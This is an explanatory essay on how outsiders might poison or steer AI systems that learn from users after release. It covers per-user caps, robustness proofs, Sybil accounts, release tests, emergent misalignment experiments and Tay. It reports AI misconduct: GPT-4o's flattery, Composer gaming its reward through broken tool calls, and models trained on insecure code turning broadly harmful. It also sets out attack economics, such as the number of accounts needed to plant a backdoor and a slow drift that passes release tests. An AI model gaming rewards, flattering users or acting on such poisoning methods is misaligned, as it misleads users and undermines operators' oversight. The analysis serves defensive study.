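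Clipping limits the effect of each message, but a user can still send thousands. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users send five messages each, and a group of 100 people sends 1,000 each. The group makes up 0.1% of users but supplies about 17% of the data. If the operator uses at most five messages from each person, the group's share falls to 0.1%. This limit may do little harm to the model, because data from many people is often more useful than the same amount from a few. Jin and colleagues found that their model learned more from 1,268 users than from 10 users who supplied a similar amount of data.

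A limit on each user doesn't protect rare subjects. If only 20 ordinary people write about a small company, with five messages each, the same group of 100 can still supply 500 of the 600 messages about it. The operator could refuse to let the chatbot learn about any subject until a large number of people have discussed it. But then the chatbot would also ignore honest corrections about small companies and little-known people, subjects on which its original data are often poorest.

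Operators can also limit how much all users together can change a system. Meta AI's developers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 in training and safety 0.3, then tested weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues had first tried to filter out ratings that marked the chatbot down for properly refusing a request, but this helped little. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. A low weight on heart reactions reduces the influence of both hostile and honest users.

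### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Most defences have passed tests only against particular attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no attack of a given kind can do more than a stated amount of harm. Earlier proofs mostly covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. Bose and colleagues proved limits on the harm from an attacker who watches the system after every update and chooses the next example accordingly.

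The clipped one-number system shows how such a proof can work. Each update moves θ by η(x − θ). Ordinary values average 0 and the attacker supplies a share α of the values, none above 1, so the incoming average is at most α whatever the attacker does. The average change in one update is therefore at most

η(α − θ).

Adding up *n* updates and rearranging gives

average θ ≤ α + (θ₀ − θₙ) ÷ (*n*η),

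where θ₀ is the starting value, θₙ is the final one, and the formula holds on average over the random order of messages. Since θ always stays between −1 and 1, the last term can't exceed 2 ÷ (*n*η). With η = 0.01, it is at most 0.002 after 100,000 updates. An attacker with 5% of the messages therefore can't hold the long-run average of θ above about 0.05, even if it can see θ at every moment.

Bose and colleagues generalised this argument. They track a function of all the weights instead of θ itself, and have a computer search for the function that gives the lowest bound. They did this for a system that estimates an average and for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. They also used the bounds to choose safer training settings, such as how much noise to add or how strongly to pull the weights towards zero.

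In one test, a classifier learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s while an attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the examples. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the bound allowed. Bose and colleagues also applied the method to a simple reward model that scored chatbot answers for helpfulness. A language model with fixed weights turned each answer into a list of numbers, and only the linear part, which scored those numbers, learned.

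The guarantee holds only if the operator knows roughly what ordinary data look like, limits the size of each input, and knows the largest share of the data that attackers might control. Each new example must also have the same chance of being hostile, so the guarantee does not cover a group that sends all its messages in one burst. Such a burst can briefly push the number well above its long-run average.

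A large language model is much harder to certify because training changes billions of weights that interact in complicated ways. Bose and colleagues left deep learning from human feedback to future work. In their image tests, they measured harm by average performance on ordinary data. A false statement about one small company would barely change that average, so an operator would need a separate guarantee for each kind of harm it wanted to rule out.

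### Fake accounts

One person with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the influence that a per-user limit allows. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It also defeats filters that check each user's record, because someone who opens a new account for every lie never builds up a bad record. Gmail's spammers used many accounts, and chatbot operators face the same problem if accounts are free.

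Limiting each account's influence still makes an attack more expensive. If an operator trains on one in every 1,000 conversations, a group that needs 250 of its own in the training data to plant a backdoor must hold about 250,000. If the operator considers at most five conversations from each account, the group needs 50,000 accounts. At a dollar each to create and run, these would cost $50,000, which would deter most pranksters but not a government or a large company. With the same limit, the group would need only 50 accounts if the operator trained on every conversation it considered.

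Operators can make it harder to steer the system with many accounts by requiring a phone number or payment for each one, or by giving new accounts less influence. The requirements also exclude honest people who share a phone, can't pay or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A patient group can get around the limit on new accounts by opening them early and using them normally until they have full influence. Operators can also look for accounts that share a device or behave in suspiciously similar ways, but a campaign by real supporters may look much the same.

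### Tests before release

An operator can test each new version and withhold it if something looks wrong, even without knowing who caused the problem. Cursor does this before each update to Composer. When OpenAI tests an update to ChatGPT, it measures skills such as math and coding, has experts talk to the model, runs safety tests and tries the new version with a small number of users.

These tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI later promised to add a test for flattery. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability, even if users seemed happy and the only evidence was its testers' impressions. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

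Adding a test after each failure can't cover behaviour that nobody has thought of. A backdoor is especially hard to find by chance. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. Operators can look for unexpected changes by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and having people read the answers that differ most, but this works only if the prompts include the affected subject.

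Users' approval is a poor release test for a system that learns from it. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts accurately forecast how many a new version would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. They suggested using it to stop releases that users would like less. But a version that has learned to please users in a harmful way would also pass. Han and colleagues warned that the score mainly captured a positive tone and needed to be used with other checks.

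A group of users can also make its changes gradually. Suppose an operator rejects any version that scores at least one point below the previous one. A group that lowers the score by half a point each time will pass every test, and after ten releases the model will score five points lower. The operator would detect the decline by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

### Delays and rollback

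An operator that waits before training on new data has time to inspect it. Meta collected conversations with BlenderBot 3 for months before training on them, so hostile users could not see their effect on it and adjust. But a delay also postpones useful corrections, and it does little against people who are willing to wait.

If a bad version gets through, the operator can return to an earlier one, as OpenAI did when a version of GPT-4o flattered users. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it affected conversations on every subject. A false claim about an obscure company might go unnoticed for a year. By then, the operator may have built many versions on the affected one, and going back would discard a year of improvements.

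Operators can often retrain a model without the hostile data, but this takes a lot of computing power. Each round of Meta AI's training on hearts used 256 specialised chips for one to two days. The operator must also have kept the earlier model, the training data and a record of which user supplied each example. Deleting conversations soon after they happen protects users' privacy but makes this retraining impossible.

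### Not learning from users

An operator can avoid all these attacks by never training on its users' messages or ratings and never sharing stored text between them. It then has to find and correct mistakes in other ways. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning, and that largely ignoring feedback leaves performance "on the table indefinitely". BlenderBot 3x partly supports this, since it improved a great deal after Meta trained it on its own conversations. But paid reviewers did much of the judging of which replies were good, so an operator can learn what people ask about without letting them decide which answers are good.

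Operators can also compromise by letting a system learn only from results they can check. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents whose weights stay fixed while they learn through a memory. After each task, the agent receives feedback such as a single yes or no, depending on whether a database ended up in the correct state. A user can't change that feedback by praising bad work. In the experiments, however, the feedback relied on a known correct answer, which most real requests don't have. A company can check whether a refund went through or a program passed its tests, but it can't check in the same way whether advice was wise or a political summary was fair.

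## Does learning after release let outsiders choose a system's goals?

A group that can change what a chatbot tells people about one company has some power over it. Whether the group can also choose the chatbot's goals is a separate question. The argument that it can has five steps:

1. A system trained in deployment comes to behave as its new data reward.
2. Outsiders choose part of those data.
3. Some of them can foresee which way their data will push the system.
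4. The operator cannot reliably tell their data from the rest.
5. So outsiders can direct the training towards ends the operator did not choose.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The outsiders' influence must also be strong enough to persist despite everyone else's data. In addition, the conclusion is about the system's ends, but the premises cover only its behaviour. Here, a system pursues an end if it brings about the same kind of result across many situations, using whatever means each one offers. A coding assistant that writes "verify=False" too often has a bad habit. If it also chose weak passwords, left out access checks and talked users out of security updates, we could reasonably say it was pursuing insecurity.

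### Frozen models and batch updates

Most chatbots do not learn while people are talking to them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. Cursor's Composer has since come fairly close, but it is a specialised programming model, and each version stays fixed until the next replaces it.

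A system can still change in lasting ways when its weights are frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses "continual learning" for adaptation within a conversation, for information that a system stores and uses later, and for changes to the weights after release. Adaptation within a conversation doesn't affect other users, but stored information can if the system uses the same store for all of them.

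Updating in batches gives people time to stop a bad change, but they still have to recognise it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a coding assistant that refuses to explain how to exploit a software flaw. Some users reply that they are security professionals. If 98 out of 100 of them are telling the truth and the model learns from users' satisfaction, it learns to help all 100. Its refusals weaken gradually, without an attacker. The paper describes a model that learns continuously, but batches of the same reactions would push a model in the same direction. A reviewer who read those batches would mostly see honest people getting help with their work.

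The operator also decides how much users' reactions count. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots improved over successive versions in public use, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers higher than useful questions. The developers kept these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. Outsiders could still affect the ranking, but they had less influence than if the system had been trained directly to win their approval.

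### Dilution and foresight

There is good reason to doubt that a few people can change a chatbot's account of a famous politician, because messages from ordinary users would dilute theirs. That reasoning is weak for an obscure company that few others discuss.

Outsiders rarely know how a company trains its models. They may not need to know this to make a narrow change, since a thumbs-up almost always makes the rated answer more likely, but they can't predict how much more likely. The coin-flip attack that Hillel and colleagues tested worked far better under one training method than under another. An outside attacker would not know which of the two the company used, or whether it used the ratings at all, so the attack might achieve nothing.

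A learning system's behaviour is harder to predict over a long series of updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in the system's state or inputs might grow until nobody could predict what it would do. They raise this as a problem for evaluators, but it would also hamper anyone trying to steer the system. They also suggest that a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one of them depending on its history. If so, a brief campaign could permanently change the system's behaviour by moving it from one pattern to another. This cannot happen to the system that stores a single number, because ordinary messages always return it to the same value. Whether it can happen to large language models is an open empirical question.

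### Telling a campaign from ordinary use

Operators sometimes recognise hostile data, as Google did with some of the false reports to Gmail. Such data is easiest to detect when the group sending it, such as spammers, wants something that ordinary users do not.

A group's attempt to steer a chatbot is much harder to detect when other users' feedback already pushes it the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when these had the potential to disempower them, for example by weakening their own judgement. The ratings applied to whole conversations and could not show how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the finding does not prove that users prefer to be disempowered. But it means that a group hoping to make people dependent on a chatbot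 could add to approval that others already give, and an operator who found the resulting change would have no reason to suspect a campaign.

Harmless-looking data can also cause problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers made models misbehave broadly by training them on individually innocuous examples, such as statements of aesthetic preference. A reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

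### From changed answers to changed goals

Those experiments belong to research on emergent misalignment, the main evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior in general. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money, although nobody had trained it on such answers.

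In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless data prevent this by training GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, the model gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then added an instruction to format each answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the coding examples. The rate of bad answers rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%. The larger share of insecure code made little difference overall, although the effect on individual questions varied a good deal.

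In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harm had spread beyond recipes, but only in prompts related to the sea. The training therefore changed more than a few answers, but it did not give the model a goal that it pursues everywhere.

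One explanation is that the training strengthens a bad character that the model can already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity that was present in a model before any harmful training. Removing this pattern during training on bad data prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding it to the untouched model caused the same misbehaviour. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics made the effect stronger in the one model tested. If this holds for other models, a group that wants to plant one false claim would do better to keep to a single subject, while a group that wants to corrupt a model generally would do better to cover many.

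Such a group would have little control over the kind of misconduct it caused. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training data. Models with almost the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, so an outsider could hardly predict them. Some attribute the spread to a latent character, others to the intent that the examples imply, and others to the training process.

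In all of these experiments, the researchers also chose the answers the models trained on, which people who rate a chatbot can't do. Evidence from real users points to smaller changes. Han and colleagues concluded that training on heart reactions had mainly changed Meta AI's tone. This doesn't rule out larger changes from ratings, because Meta's users weren't trying to change anything else.

### Which systems the argument fits

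The table shows how far the evidence supports each premise for systems whose learning is public knowledge.

| System | Follows its new data | Outsiders choose some of the data | Outsiders can foresee the push | Operator cannot reliably tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: Google caught some attempts |
| Meta AI and Composer | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |
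| Small chatbots retrained on conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | True of well-disguised abuse |
| Small models trained on simulated ratings | Yes, but weakly for facts in free answers | Yes | Yes, for narrow changes | Untested |
| Agents with shared memory | Yes, without new weights | Yes | Yes | True of some attacks |

Tay can't help answer this question because nobody outside Microsoft knows whether new data changed its behavior at all. In experiments on other systems, outsiders did choose the system's goals, if "goals" means particular answers or habits. They got chatbots to insult people who used a certain word, and got agents to confuse one patient with another. No experiment has shown that people who can only write messages and rate answers can give a model a goal it pursues across situations. Research on emergent misalignment makes this conceivable, but the experimenters had far more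 control over the training.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes other ways a model's goals might change after release. A model that reasons about its own objectives might revise them and keep the revision, and goals might spread between copies of a model through shared memory or online learning. If so, outsiders could start a change that neither they nor the operator could control, so they would not have chosen the resulting goals.

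### Finding a gap and training it in

A more modest claim is that outsiders will find the extreme behaviours that an operator failed to rule out. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related problem in which the system itself finds the gaps. If a system searches for the best way to meet some criterion and its designers forbid the option it ranks highest, it may choose the most similar option that they did not forbid. Designers who block bad behaviours one at a time may therefore face a long series of similar ones.

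Microsoft had prepared answers for Tay on some dangerous subjects, but users found that the echo command bypassed them. Thousands of people trying things out and telling each other what worked were enough to find a way around Tay's rules, without Tay itself searching for one.

A system can also find a flaw in its reward during training without a user's help, as Composer did when it learned that broken tool calls would spare it a bad reward. People can exploit such a flaw on purpose too, which researchers call adversarial Goodhart. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody uses it for control, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2018) lists adversaries as one of four ways this happens. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* explains that adversaries have an incentive to tie their own goal to the measure, as spammers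 did with Gmail's "Not Spam" button.

A gap that users have found becomes permanent only if the system records the bad output, something marks it as good, the operator selects it for training, and the training makes such output more likely for other people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the replies. An operator that treated praise as approval, without checking what the user was praising, could have trained the next version on that conversation. The example does not show that any company has done this.

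The difference matters most when the operator tries to repair the damage. Microsoft could have removed Tay's echo command by deleting one function. When a system has learned a behaviour through training, blocking the inputs that taught it may not remove the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the code. The study of the persona subspace likewise found that no edit to the weights after training removed the disposition. The operator would then have to restore a copy saved before the training.

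Tay clearly shows only that users can find a weakness in a chatbot. There is no good evidence that the messages they used to exploit it changed Tay's later replies.

### Who was responsible for Tay

Microsoft's Peter Lee emphasized that users had attacked Tay, but he accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it. He said the company had tested Tay with diverse groups of users under various conditions. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that this testing made Microsoft's position worse because it showed that the company knew harm was possible. They wrote that software which learns from the public "always has this sort of vulnerability", and that not knowing exactly how it will behave does not excuse its developers, who should expect surprises and prepare for them.

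They held that the developers, the learning software and the people who train it all share some responsibility. But they asked the most of developers, who they said should begin with volunteers in a controlled setting, submit to something like the ethics boards that review university experiments, and be open about what they don't know. They also argued that if staff had checked Tay's messages before the public saw them, the trolls would have lost their audience and could not have known whether they had succeeded.

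Miller and colleagues weaken their argument by assuming that Tay learned its abuse. If most of the worst tweets came from the echo command, the fault was an ordinary lapse in testing. Microsoft would then have even less excuse, but the episode would be little help in deciding whether learning software needs special rules. GPT-4o's flattery better supports their case for such rules, because it arose from training and passed OpenAI's tests.

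In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied how people explained Tay's behavior, using 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different user. They found two common views. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugliness of those who had talked to it. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy thought both views were incomplete. They attributed Tay's behavior to "symbiotic agency", meaning that the bot's design and its users' actions produced it together, and pointed out that XiaoIce, which used similar technology, had behaved very differently on Chinese networks.

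That describes the causes well, since even the echo command needed a programmer to write it and a user to supply the text. But it does not settle how to divide the blame, because people can contribute jointly to a harm while differing in what they intended, knew and could have prevented. The trolls intended the abuse, while Microsoft could have prevented it for everyone. Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, made the point about prevention in a tweet that Neff and Nagy quote, saying that designers have failed if they do not ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people.

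Continual learning could make liability harder to divide. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. Control over the model's behavior has passed to the agent, who knows the least about the model, did not intend the change and probably could not have detected it. Wilf-Townsend does not settle who is liable, though he sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal.

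In his example, the agent's own tool changes as the agent uses it. When everybody shares one model, the operator still decides which data enter the training and can compare each version with the last, which an individual user can't do. The operator should therefore keep most of the responsibility for a shared model, even when it can also blame a deliberate campaign.

### When the public should have influence

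In the argument about outsiders, the operator's choices are the standard and any departure from them is a failure. That is a reasonable way to think about security, but it leaves out the political question of whether the public should have a say. If the public has no influence over a widely used model, a company's staff alone decide how it describes contested events, whom it treats with suspicion and which requests it refuses. The people affected often know things that the staff do not. Jackson and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that a reward which captures what users want must lead to a better model, although they were writing about code quality and not about anyone's right to influence the model.

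Suppose a chatbot gives an outdated account of a rare disease. Two hundred patients agree to mark the answer down and explain the error, while a drug company pays an agency to run 200 accounts that praise answers recommending its product. Both groups are small, coordinated and deliberate, and both may dominate the data on the subject. Both count as deliberate steering under the definition used, so that definition does not distinguish legitimate influence from capture.

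The most obvious difference is that the patients are 200 people, while one company runs all the accounts. The patients could also announce their campaign without ruining it, but the company's campaign works only if other users mistake advertising for independent opinion. Secrecy is therefore a good sign of capture. Openness alone doesn't make influence legitimate, though. Tay's trolls were real people who shared their instructions on a public message board, but the targets of their abuse had no say.

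The operator's consent does not determine whether outside influence is legitimate either. A company may welcome influence that harms users, such as ratings that make its chatbot more flattering and more profitable, and it may resist a justified complaint.

Much depends on what a group is trying to change. Users' preferences are good evidence about whether a chatbot should make jokes, but not about whether a drug works. Instead of using ratings, it would be better for the patients to submit their evidence, have somebody competent check it, and let other people challenge the correction. Miller and colleagues suggested something similar for Candid, a social network whose software screened out hostile posts. They proposed letting users appeal so that the developers could use borderline cases to guide what the software learned. An appeal gives outsiders influence through reasons that others can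 examine, so submitting a bad reason from 200 accounts doesn't make it stronger.

Users should probably not be able to alter some protections through their interactions with a system, such as a chatbot's refusal to abuse the people it talks to. The slides of a *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) on continual learning list how flexible a model's values should be among the field's open questions, and label it a question of ethics and society. Currently, the companies that train the models decide this themselves, mostly without telling users how much a thumbs-up affects the model.
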